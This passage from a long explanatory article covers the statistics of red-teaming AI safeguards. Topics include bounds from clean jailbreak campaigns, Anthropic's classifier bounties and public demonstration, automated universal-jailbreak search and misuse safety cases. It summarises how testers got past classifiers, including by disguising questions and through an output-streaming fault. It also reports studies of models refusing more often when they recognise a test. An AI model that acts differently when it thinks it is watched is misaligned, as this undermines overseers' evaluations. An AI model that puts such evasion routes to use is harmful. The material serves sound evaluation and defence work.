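| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 2.92 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 10% | 0.00002 | 15.85 |

The team in the third row fails only 10% of the time against weak safeguards and 15% of the time against strong ones, so its failures may be due to chance rather than to strong safeguards. Five of them are weaker evidence of strong safeguards than one failure by the team in the second row, even though both teams break 90% of weak systems. A team's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much its failures show.

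A clean result from very strong testers can still be informative. The ratio depends on how often they fail, so small differences in success rates near 100% matter a great deal. If the team in the third row broke weak safeguards 99% of the time rather than 90%, one failure would cut the odds that the safeguards are weak by a factor of 15, even though the team also breaks 85% of strong systems.

An evaluator can estimate q1 with a positive control, but a small control gives an imprecise estimate. If ten testers attack a breakable system and all ten succeed, the evaluator can apply the same formula to successes instead of failures, and can be confident only that q1 is at least 74.1%. If q1 is 74.1% and q0 is 10%, a clean campaign provides 1.80 bits of evidence, compared with 3.17 bits if q1 is 90%. Establishing that q1 is at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

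### When a capability can be declared absent

Capability tests raise a similar problem when developers want to claim that a model can't do something dangerous. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treats this as a one-sided test. The evaluator first sets a threshold, p0, for how often the model may succeed. After n independent trials with k successes, she asks whether she can conclude that the true success rate is below p0.

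If k is zero, this is the upper bound again. With a threshold of 1%, the evaluator needs 299 trials without a success. The paper also considers power, which here is the chance that a model below the threshold passes the test. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has only a 74% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance. A developer whose model is good enough may therefore fail the test and be tempted to rerun it until the model passes.

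A longer test that allows one success partly avoids this problem. With 473 trials and at most one success, the evaluator can still conclude at the 95% standard that the rate is below 1%, and the model with a true rate of 0.1% now passes 92% of the time. This design is sensible for a capability test or a static test of a classifier's block rate, but bad for a search for universal jailbreaks, because the one allowed success could be the method that everyone copies.

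Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability ran too few trials to support the thresholds in their accompanying policy claims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability in general. AISI says evaluators should put less trust in the argument that a model is safe because it lacks a capability as the model's results approach the level at which it would need stronger protection.

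Developers can't use the argument from inability for safeguards, because safeguards matter only when the model could give a harmful answer. But they can adopt other parts of the method, by setting the threshold before testing starts, calculating the power, and correcting for testing several subjects at once. A developer that tests five subjects at the 95% standard has up to five chances to be wrong. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by five, which raises the number of clean prompts needed to exclude a 1% failure rate from 299 to 459 in each subject.

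The paper also proposes checking the evidence after every trial and stopping once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. As with AISI's optstop tool, the reduction applies to fixed prompts in random order but not to an adaptive search. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an auditor has a fixed budget of trials to find a weakness and chooses each trial based on earlier ones, no valid procedure can pass the system early with any useful statistical power.

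An auditor trying to show a failure, by contrast, can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. She can't use an ordinary significance test for this, because if she keeps checking it, she will eventually get a positive result by chance. Zhou and colleagues instead treat each trial as a bet against the system. If the system is sound, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so an auditor whose stake has grown twentyfold has evidence of a failure at the 95% standard, whenever she stops.

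### Attackers search

The upper bound for 520 prompts applies to new prompts drawn from the same source, but attackers choose prompts they expect to work. A failure rate of 0.57% could mean that every request has a small chance of getting through, or that one kind of request, making up 0.57% of the list, gets through every time. An attacker who finds that kind can keep using it. The rate also isn't very low for an attacker who can automate attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.57% chance of success, 520 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time.

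Counting each whole campaign as one trial partly solves this problem, because the trial then includes the testers' search for an attack that works. The bound becomes an upper limit on how often similar testers would succeed if they searched in the same way. It doesn't account for the ways real attackers may differ from these testers.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between two easily confused claims, that the system has no weak area and that this particular auditor's search won't find one. A clean audit supports only the second, unless the auditor is good enough to find any weak area eventually and has a large enough budget.

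One simulation used an AI system that answered hard science questions well except in part of chemistry. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed it. Those passes were correct in that the system had survived the audits, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that it was sound. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often. They also needed considerably more trials to pass a system with no weakness, as one would want from a demanding test.

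The same thing happened with real software that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of information. An auditor without access to the categories still learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. However, these experiments tested for weak areas that covered at least 5% of the cases. A jailbreak may depend on odd wording that would never turn up in a random sample, and the guarantees don't cover such cases.

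Another difficulty with the likelihood ratio is measuring q0, the chance of success against strong safeguards. This requires a system that everyone agrees is strong, and there may not be one. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q0, which tends to understate the evidence. A developer could also set q0 by definition, counting safeguards as strong if such a team breaks them in no more than 10% of campaigns.

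This still leaves out the systems in between. A team that breaks weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time might break a mediocre one half the time. One clean campaign then reduces the odds of weak against strong to a ninth of what they were, but the odds of mediocre against strong only to 56%. Reducing the latter to about 5% takes five clean campaigns. An evaluator who considers only weak and strong systems will overestimate how much the first campaign has shown.

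Shared blind spots are probably the most serious problem, because repeating the same kind of test doesn't reveal them. Suppose half of all weak systems have a flaw that 90% of the available testers would find, and the other half have a flaw that none of them would find. On average, a tester breaks a weak system 45% of the time. If strong systems never break, the formula gives five clean campaigns a ratio of 0.55^5, or 0.05. The true ratio is about 0.5, because half of the weak systems pass every campaign. An evaluator who started at even odds would put the chance of weak safeguards at about 5% when it should be 33%. Another hundred clean campaigns by the same kind of tester wouldn't lower that 33%, but a single one by someone with a different background might.

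Kaur, the preprint's only author, works at APIsec Research Labs, and a security firm has some commercial interest in persuading people that skilled testing is worth more than free lists of prompts. The preprint's harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur concedes that published estimates for leading models are sparse. None of this affects the formulas, which are elementary enough for anyone to check in a few minutes. Kaur argues only that developers should do this calculation before they test, and doesn't claim that the mathematics is new.

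That advice is sound even though the assumptions are rarely met. Related prompts, testers who share habits, and flaws that nobody knows how to look for all make a clean result more likely when safeguards are weak, so the evidence is weaker than the formula implies. The main exception is a team with more skill or better access than the attackers, whose failure to break the safeguards can be stronger evidence than the formula implies. For attackers similar to the testers, the exact bound is a best case, so a developer can use it to show in advance that a planned test is too small. To claim that fewer than one skilled tester in twenty would succeed, a developer needs at least 59 clean, independent searches. A developer that can run only ten has to claim less or look for another kind of evidence.

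## A worked example from the Constitutional Classifiers bounty

Few developers can arrange 59 clean searches, but Anthropic had 183 active testers in a bounty on its first Constitutional Classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. When it published that result in early 2025, Anthropic also let anyone attack a similar system for a week, and someone found a universal jailbreak. The two tests are a good check on the formulas because we know what happened after the clean result.

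### The bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty on a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one reading users' messages and the other reading the model's answers as it produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 800 people applied and that Anthropic invited 405 after another Claude model scored applicants for effort, skill and ethics. Of those invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

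Participants had two months to find one method that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of details that a helpful-only model usually gives, and passed answers that scored at least half that model's average score. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and $95,000 in all. Anthropic also described the system's design to participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

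The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's summary is the low end of an estimate. Researchers divided the usage logs into time slots, counted the slots in which each person was active, and chose a slot length that made the totals match the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would inflate all three numbers.

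Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28, mostly because they didn't apply or concerned the wrong subject. None of the other 85 contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, though, and Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of requests in a subject. A report with eight answers would have counted as universal under FAR.AI's threshold of more than three quarters. When graders required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report had more than five acceptable answers.

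Some of the nine were probably less serious than their scores indicated. In many high-scoring reports, participants had made the questions vaguer to get past the classifiers, and earned points for long answers full of related technical terms but without usable instructions. The researchers concluded that participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the safeguards. The two examples they published support this conclusion, but it is the developer's own interpretation of its failures, made after seeing the results.

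One report did appear to answer everything. Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had connected the output classifier. The fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this success because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier alone, but customers of a product with the same fault would have received the text too. Anthropic later decided to treat jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

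The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to sell. The clean result therefore applies to a system that customers never used, and reducing refusals enough to sell it would probably have made it easier to break.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions, arranged as levels, and an automatic grader showed users whether each answer passed. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

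Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because its finder had to feed in parts of the last answer and rework the method for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question but didn't meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

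Even a successful method took a lot of work to apply. Participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. Most passing answers only just passed. On the fifth question, they averaged 5.1 points, where the pass mark was 5 and a helpful-only model averaged 8.6. But participants moved on as soon as they passed, so we don't know how much more detail they could have got.

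Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but these figures cover only the users who passed the first question. Altogether, 13,960 users spent over 10,000 hours on more than 800,000 chats. The 3,700 hours may be slightly too low for the 339, because The Decoder (2025) quotes Anthropic's Jan Leike giving the same number of hours and about as many messages on 9 February, the day before the demonstration closed.

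The two tests are easy to confuse. Anthropic's own 2026 post mentions a single bounty programme that produced one universal jailbreak, which matches the result of the February demonstration but not that of the two-month bounty.

### Applying the bound

With no successes among 183 testers, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/183), or 1.6% per tester. The result is therefore compatible with a system that about one in 62 such testers could break. Counting the success that came through the infrastructure fault would raise the bound to 2.6%.

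In the demonstration, 1 of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 bounty participants had had the same chance, the probability of all of them failing would have been (338/339)^183, or 58%. A clean bounty would therefore have been more likely than not, so the two results need not conflict.

The 58% depends on whom and what one counts in the demonstration:

| Counted as a success | Counted as testers | Success rate | Chance that 183 testers all fail |
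|---|---|---|---|
| The universal jailbreak | The 339 who passed the first question | 0.29% | 58% |
| The universal and borderline jailbreaks | The same 339 | 0.59% | 34% |
| Any way of passing all eight levels | The same 339 | 1.2% | 11% |
| The universal jailbreak | All 13,960 users | 0.007% | 99% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons. The third includes two participants whose methods Anthropic didn't consider universal. The fourth counts thousands of people as serious attackers, though they may have sent a few messages out of curiosity.

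One success is also very little data for estimating a rate. At 95% confidence, 1 in 339 is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 61. At a rate of 1 in 61, the bounty would have had a clean result only 5% of the time.

Counting hours instead of people gives a lower figure than 58%. If testers find an average of one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours, they have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Across the 90% interval for the bounty's hours, that chance ranges from 13% to 42%. On these estimates, a clean result was less likely than not, but still unsurprising.

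### What the calculation leaves out

These comparisons treat 522 people as interchangeable testers of one system, but the bounty and the demonstration used different builds. Anthropic had been working to reduce refusals, so the demonstration's classifiers were presumably less strict than the prototype's. If so, the bounty's chance of a clean result was higher than 58%.

The demonstration used different questions too. In the bounty, over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so replacing two or three questions could have changed the result. The demonstration's rules also made it easier, because users could submit answers to the grader repeatedly, while bounty participants could resubmit only once.

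Anthropic also used different criteria for whom to count. All 339 had already got a prohibited answer out of the system, but a bounty participant could count as active without ever getting one. If only 60 of the 183 were skilled enough to get one answer, the upper bound for testers with that much skill would be 4.9%, three times the figure for the whole group.

Effort is probably the most serious omission. The four participants who passed every level in the demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Bounty participants averaged about 26 hours, and an average like this usually combines a few people who worked very hard with many who gave up early. If only 30 bounty participants searched for as long as those four did, the bound for searches of that length is 9.5%. The other 153 might have succeeded if they had kept going.

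Participants may also have shared ideas or started from the same published jailbreaks, in which case the 183 failures count as fewer than 183 independent trials. All four winners of the demonstration finished in its last two days. They may have learned from one another, but people who each needed 33 hours or more would have finished late in the week anyway.

Apart from the stricter build and the tougher rules, most of these omissions make 1.6% too low a limit for skilled people who keep trying. The figure describes the typical active participant, but a developer most needs to worry about the skilled and persistent ones.

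### Why the automated result answers another question

The fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, mentioned earlier, comes from an automated test that Anthropic published alongside the bounty. This test used yet another system, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that Anthropic had trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to block chemical weapons requests.

Software combined jailbreak techniques into about 10,000 prompts based on ten questions. Researchers removed any prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. The 86% is therefore the share of the remaining prompts that got past the model's refusal training. The success rate of jailbreaks in general could be much lower.

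With classifiers, about 440 of 10,000 prompts (4.4%) still succeeded in the automated test. That figure can't be compared directly with the bounty result because the two tests defined success differently. The automated grader required only a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. The bounty required half the detail, and one method had to work on all ten questions, which no single technique in the automated test did.

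The automated test used a fixed list, while bounty participants could adapt their attacks, so a good result on the test doesn't guarantee one in the bounty. The demonstration's classifiers also covered chemical weapons and were probably similar to the ones in the automated test. If so, participants found a universal jailbreak within a week for a system that blocked over 95% of the list.

A better controlled comparison comes from the bounty's own prompts. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of them on versions of the model with different safeguards:

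| Version | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers clearly did most of the blocking. But about five in six prompts failed even without safeguards, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to disguise them. Most of the failed attempts in the log are therefore not evidence that the safeguards worked, and a developer that quoted the raw number of attempts would overstate how much it had tested them.

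### The next generation

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty on updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and brought back participants from the earlier programme, who already knew how such systems behaved.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports results from human red teaming of four successive designs, each tested with eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that answers at least six of the questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the last column, a universal jailbreak has to answer all eight.

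| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

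Further testing produced four universal jailbreaks against the two-classifier design that had survived the first bounty. The testers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours on each, about as long as the average participant had spent on the prototype.

The production version's clean result comes from 1,736 hours of red-teaming, far fewer than in the 2025 bounty. At the demonstration's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, a test of that length would have a 63% chance of finding none. The number of attempts provides only slightly stronger evidence. If the production version were as weak as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would have a 32% chance of producing no universal jailbreak and a 12% chance of producing at most one high-risk vulnerability. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the evidence of an improvement is even weaker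 than these figures suggest.

The production version may well be harder to break, because it judges answers together with the questions. The previous generation judged answers alone, which testers had exploited. The gain in usability is much better established. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, whereas the 2025 prototype refused 44%. The clean result therefore at least applies to a system practical enough for Anthropic to deploy.

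The result is clean only if a universal jailbreak must work on all eight questions. A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes universal jailbreaks as methods that consistently work on "a majority of target queries". The one high-risk vulnerability would seem to meet that description, since it got the model to answer at least six of the eight.

Anthropic's permanent *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological threats and gives participants free access to the same model and classifiers that protect its most advanced product. This solves the prototype's problem, since testers attack what customers use. However, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. An outsider who hears of no successes therefore can't tell whether there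 were any.

The table's zero for the third design covers only the bounty. Participants found no universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, almost three times as many as they made against the production version. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that a fully automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, a type of defence that had withstood thousands of hours of human red teaming. The bounds from Anthropic's bounties don't cover an attacker who uses this kind of automated search, however many hours the human testers worked.

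## From a test result to risk in real use

The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty may differ from real attackers, who choose their own requests, outnumber any red team, and can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. The model may also refuse less often in ordinary use than in a test, if it can distinguish the two.

### Different requests, people and time

Some real requests are too dangerous to give to testers, so a developer may substitute milder ones. Clymer and colleagues accept this if the developer can justify it, for example by showing that it trains its safeguards equally thoroughly on both kinds of request. Safeguards trained less thoroughly on the real requests may block the milder ones and let the real ones through. The test requests should also cover each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need, and the staff who build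 the safeguards shouldn't see them.

The test is harsher on the safeguards than real use in one respect, because testers can start with whichever request looks easiest, while an attacker needs answers in the order his project requires.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that developers often don't specify which attackers they have in mind. Zhang proposes that, before testing begins, they describe those attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A description like "experienced red-teamers" covers only the first, so a reader can't tell whether the result applies to a microbiologist who needs help with one step, or to someone prepared to spend a year on the project.

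With more time, attackers can also use methods published after the test ended, such as UK AISI's automated search.

### Why the number of attackers matters

Suppose each attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 attackers work independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1000, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is 10% with 100 attackers and 95% with 3,000.

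Real attackers aren't fully independent. Many start from the same public methods and fail for the same reasons, which makes it less likely that anyone succeeds. But a success does much more harm if the attacker shares it. If no one shares their method, an average of one attacker in the 1,000 ends up with a working one. If the first to find one publishes it, the average is 632, because 63% of the time all 1,000 have it.

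To keep the chance that any of the 1,000 attackers succeeds below 5%, a developer would need each attacker's chance to be below about 1 in 19,500. Showing that with the upper bound from the rule of three would take more than 58,000 clean, independent campaigns. Nobody can run a test that large, so for a widely available model a clean result can't establish that no one will find a universal jailbreak. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who made the broader point to Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

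A developer can instead estimate how much it costs to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI does this in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), using a random search for universal jailbreaks in each subject. When the search finds none, FAR.AI reports a statistical lower bound on the cost, as one would for a tester who ran out of time. It also points out that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards may turn to another model. Strong safeguards may therefore reduce the harm done with a developer's own model by more than they reduce harm overall.

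### When a model recognises a test

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the request looks like a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, its refusal rate will be higher in testing than in real use.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (August 2026), Zhuang and Aranguri reported running the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. They chose the requests from Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark that most often drew remarks about testing.

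| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of what the model will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |

The remaining runs contained references to both kinds of test or to a test with no stated purpose, or were too short to grade. The model refused 44.7% of the time across all graded runs, ten percentage points more than in the runs with no mention of a test.

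The difference remains when every request counts equally, so a few unusual requests don't explain it. The model still refused 73.6% of the time when it mentioned a test of its refusals and 38.8% when it mentioned none. But if a request looks especially suspicious on one run, that could prompt both the remark and the refusal, so the table doesn't show that the remark causes the refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted such remarks into the model's reasoning to test for causation, but their paper contradicts itself about the direction of the effect, so that experiment doesn't help much.

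Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a study in which stated awareness raised refusals by the model Kimi K2.5 with one that found little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models. In the experiments in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), suppressing models' internal signals of being in a test made some models more willing to carry out harmful requests and others less willing.

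The internal signals linked to a model's awareness of being tested overlap with the ones that produce refusals. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified internal units whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was in a test, and held 5,000 of them at their ordinary level. This cut remarks about testing from 12.6–51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused less often, even on runs where it wouldn't have mentioned a test anyway. The missing remarks explained only 4–10% of that fall, while about half came from the units' direct contribution to refusal.

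Feng and colleagues' experiment shows that suppressing a model's test awareness may also weaken refusal directly. If the model complies more often after the suppression, a developer therefore can't conclude that it will comply as often with users. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests can instead lead the developer to underestimate test awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output misses any awareness the model doesn't state.

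For a system with several layers of safeguards, the model recognizing that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem than the number of attackers. A classifier that judges only the text should treat the same request alike in testing and in use, so test recognition mainly affects refusal training. A developer that relies heavily on refusal training should report refusal rates separately for runs in which the model mentions being tested and runs in which it doesn't.

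### A safety case for misuse

Developers need some way to decide whether safeguards are good enough even though someone may eventually break them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks which measurement a developer should use, and what value of it would be acceptable for a given level of risk. The safety case that Clymer and colleagues published in May 2025 is one answer, worked out for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. Its main claims, in order, are:

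1. With its safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a stated threshold.
2. The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway, such as making a certain kind of weapon.
3. The risk from that pathway stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its own policies.
4. The safeguards will remain in place and effective for as long as the assistant is available.

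The first claim is the conclusion, and the others support it. The third depends on a forecast. The developer has to show that its tests don't understate the risk a month ahead, that the forecast risk is currently below the threshold, and that it can correct any problem within a month of noticing it.

Red teaming provides evidence for the forecast but not for the second claim, which depends on capability tests and expert judgment. If the experts overlooked a pathway, even a perfect red-team result wouldn't cover it.

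Each tester's result is a curve showing the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. A partly helpful answer counts as a fraction of a request. If a tester gets nothing for 30 hours and then 50 answers in a morning, she has probably found a universal jailbreak. If she gets 50 answers at a steady pace, each one may need a new trick, in which case publishing one would help other people much less than publishing a universal jailbreak.

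The developer then combines the curves and extends them past the end of the test. Extending them is hardest after a clean result, because every curve is flat at zero and doesn't show when it will rise. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because extrapolation is so difficult.

The developer also adds the time lost to account bans to the curves. The separate ban test described earlier needs to run only once for each set of identity checks.

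The test also has to adjust how often jailbreaks are patched. The hypothetical developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A novice can use only a few answers a day because he has to act on them before he needs more, and his jailbreak may have stopped working by the next morning. A tester with prepared requests could get them all answered before the repair. The test system therefore patches after three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

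The safety case also has to show that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that involve helping novices build weapons, and that models in 2025 couldn't deceive testers reliably enough to get through safety testing. Their argument doesn't address the simpler possibility in the Qwen3-32B results, that a model with no hidden goal refuses more often when a request looks like a test.

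### From added effort to added risk

Suppose the curves show that evading the safeguards adds 60 days to an attacker's project. Whether that is enough depends on how many attackers would put in another 60 days. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with what they call an uplift model, which has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts, here per year | Experts on the threat |
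| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How the time that attackers invest varies between them | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks him | Experts, using capability tests |
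| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team |

The risk in any situation is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success across attackers who invest different amounts of time:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

For the guarded assistant, this needs a new success curve, p_post. The model obtains it by shifting the unguarded curve:

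p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with the unguarded assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. With the guarded one, he needs another E(r) days for evasion to get the same answers. The safeguards therefore delay his project but don't change its chance of success once he has the answers. Because E(r) varies between attackers, a full calculation has to average over its possible values.

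The added risk, or uplift, is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. The second term should use p_none, but the paper's formula has p_pre. This is apparently a mistake, because with p_pre the uplift could never be positive.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they say a developer can make each one conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A real assistant might also make the project look feasible and so persuade people to start, which would raise *a*. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false when attackers share a jailbreak.

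Some of the inputs are measurable, at least in principle. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should use studies with human participants to measure how much further people get towards causing harm with a model than with conventional tools. Such studies could help estimate the difference between p_none and p_pre. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the estimated chance of a successful attack with AI by the chance without it. The estimated chance was higher with current AI in all but two of its attack scenarios, assuming that attackers can get access to it. E(r) is meant to capture how far safeguards prevent that access.

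### A worked example

Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Each needs 100 answers from an AI assistant to have any chance of success, and someone who gets them all has a 10% chance. Without safeguards, the assistant answers five requests a day, so getting all the answers takes 20 days, and 40% of attackers are willing to spend that long. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.4 a year.

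The red team finds that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes an extra 60 days. The project now takes 80 days, and only 5% of attackers are willing to work that long, so expected successes fall to 10 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.05 a year. Once a universal jailbreak is public, the extra 60 days disappear and expected successes return to 0.4 a year, even though the developer hasn't changed the safeguards and all the red team's measurements before release were correct.

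To see what a clean result would add, suppose also that the share of attackers willing to continue halves every 20 days, which matches the 40% at 20 days and the 5% at 80.

| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Length of the whole project | Attackers willing to spend it | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 40% | 0.40 |
| 5 days | 25 days | 34% | 0.34 |
| 20 days | 40 days | 20% | 0.20 |
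| 40 days | 60 days | 10% | 0.10 |
| 60 days | 80 days | 5% | 0.05 |

The eight testers in the earlier example each searched for 40 hours, or five working days, without success. On a cautious reading, their clean result lowers the estimate only from 0.40 to 0.34, because one more hour might have produced a universal jailbreak that unlocks all 100 answers at once. Even 0.34 may be too low if attackers are faster than these testers.

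To support the figure of 0.05, each tester would have to search for 60 days, or 480 hours, without success. Adding testers at 40 hours each would make the second row of the table more certain but wouldn't justify moving to a lower row. A developer could argue that novices are much slower than its testers, as AISI expects, but it would need evidence of how much slower.

### Responding after release

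The example shows why testing has to continue after release. A developer that stopped testing at launch would still report 0.05 after the true figure had returned to 0.4. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer strengthens the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access if testing shows the estimated risk is about to cross the threshold.

A developer has to respond to a new jailbreak before attackers can make much use of it. Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Because attackers' attempts take time, risk rose gradually and crossed the threshold after three months. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore have up to two months to notice the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on inputs they chose for illustration.

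In the worked example, one month would leave less margin. Someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears and works every day has all 100 answers after 20 days, and someone already halfway through needs only ten more days. Suppose the developer's limit is 0.1 expected successes a year, and that the annual rate rises from 0.05 to 0.4 as soon as a jailbreak appears and falls back as soon as it stops working. One month of exposure a year gives a total of about 0.08, which is within the limit, but two months give about 0.11, which exceeds it.

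The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers. If the number of attempts doubled while the jailbreak was public, a single month would exceed the limit in the example. If the finder keeps a jailbreak private, the developer's month to respond starts only when it notices the jailbreak.

Preparation can save some of this time. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their response before release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also take it offline, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. However, Zhang points out that developers can't recall copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that users can remove these models' safeguards. For these models, the developer has to complete the whole argument before release.

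The safety case also fails where a few answers are enough for serious harm. In the worked example, evasion takes an average of 0.6 days per answer. If an attacker needed only one answer, safeguards that added 60 days to the original project would delay him by less than a day, and he could finish before anyone noticed. Clymer and colleagues leave threats this fast as an open question. The safety case therefore doesn't cover much cyber misuse, where one software flaw may be enough.

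Cyberattacks can also take many routes, which makes a representative set of requests hard to write. The paper suggests testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get it with the rest.

### Doubts about the model, and what has followed it

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. The least certain input in the worked example is probably the share of attackers who would spend 80 days, set at 5%. Experts have to guess this share because nobody can survey the attackers. If the true share were 15%, expected successes would be 0.15 a year and the system would fail the 0.1 limit, even though the red team's results would be the same.

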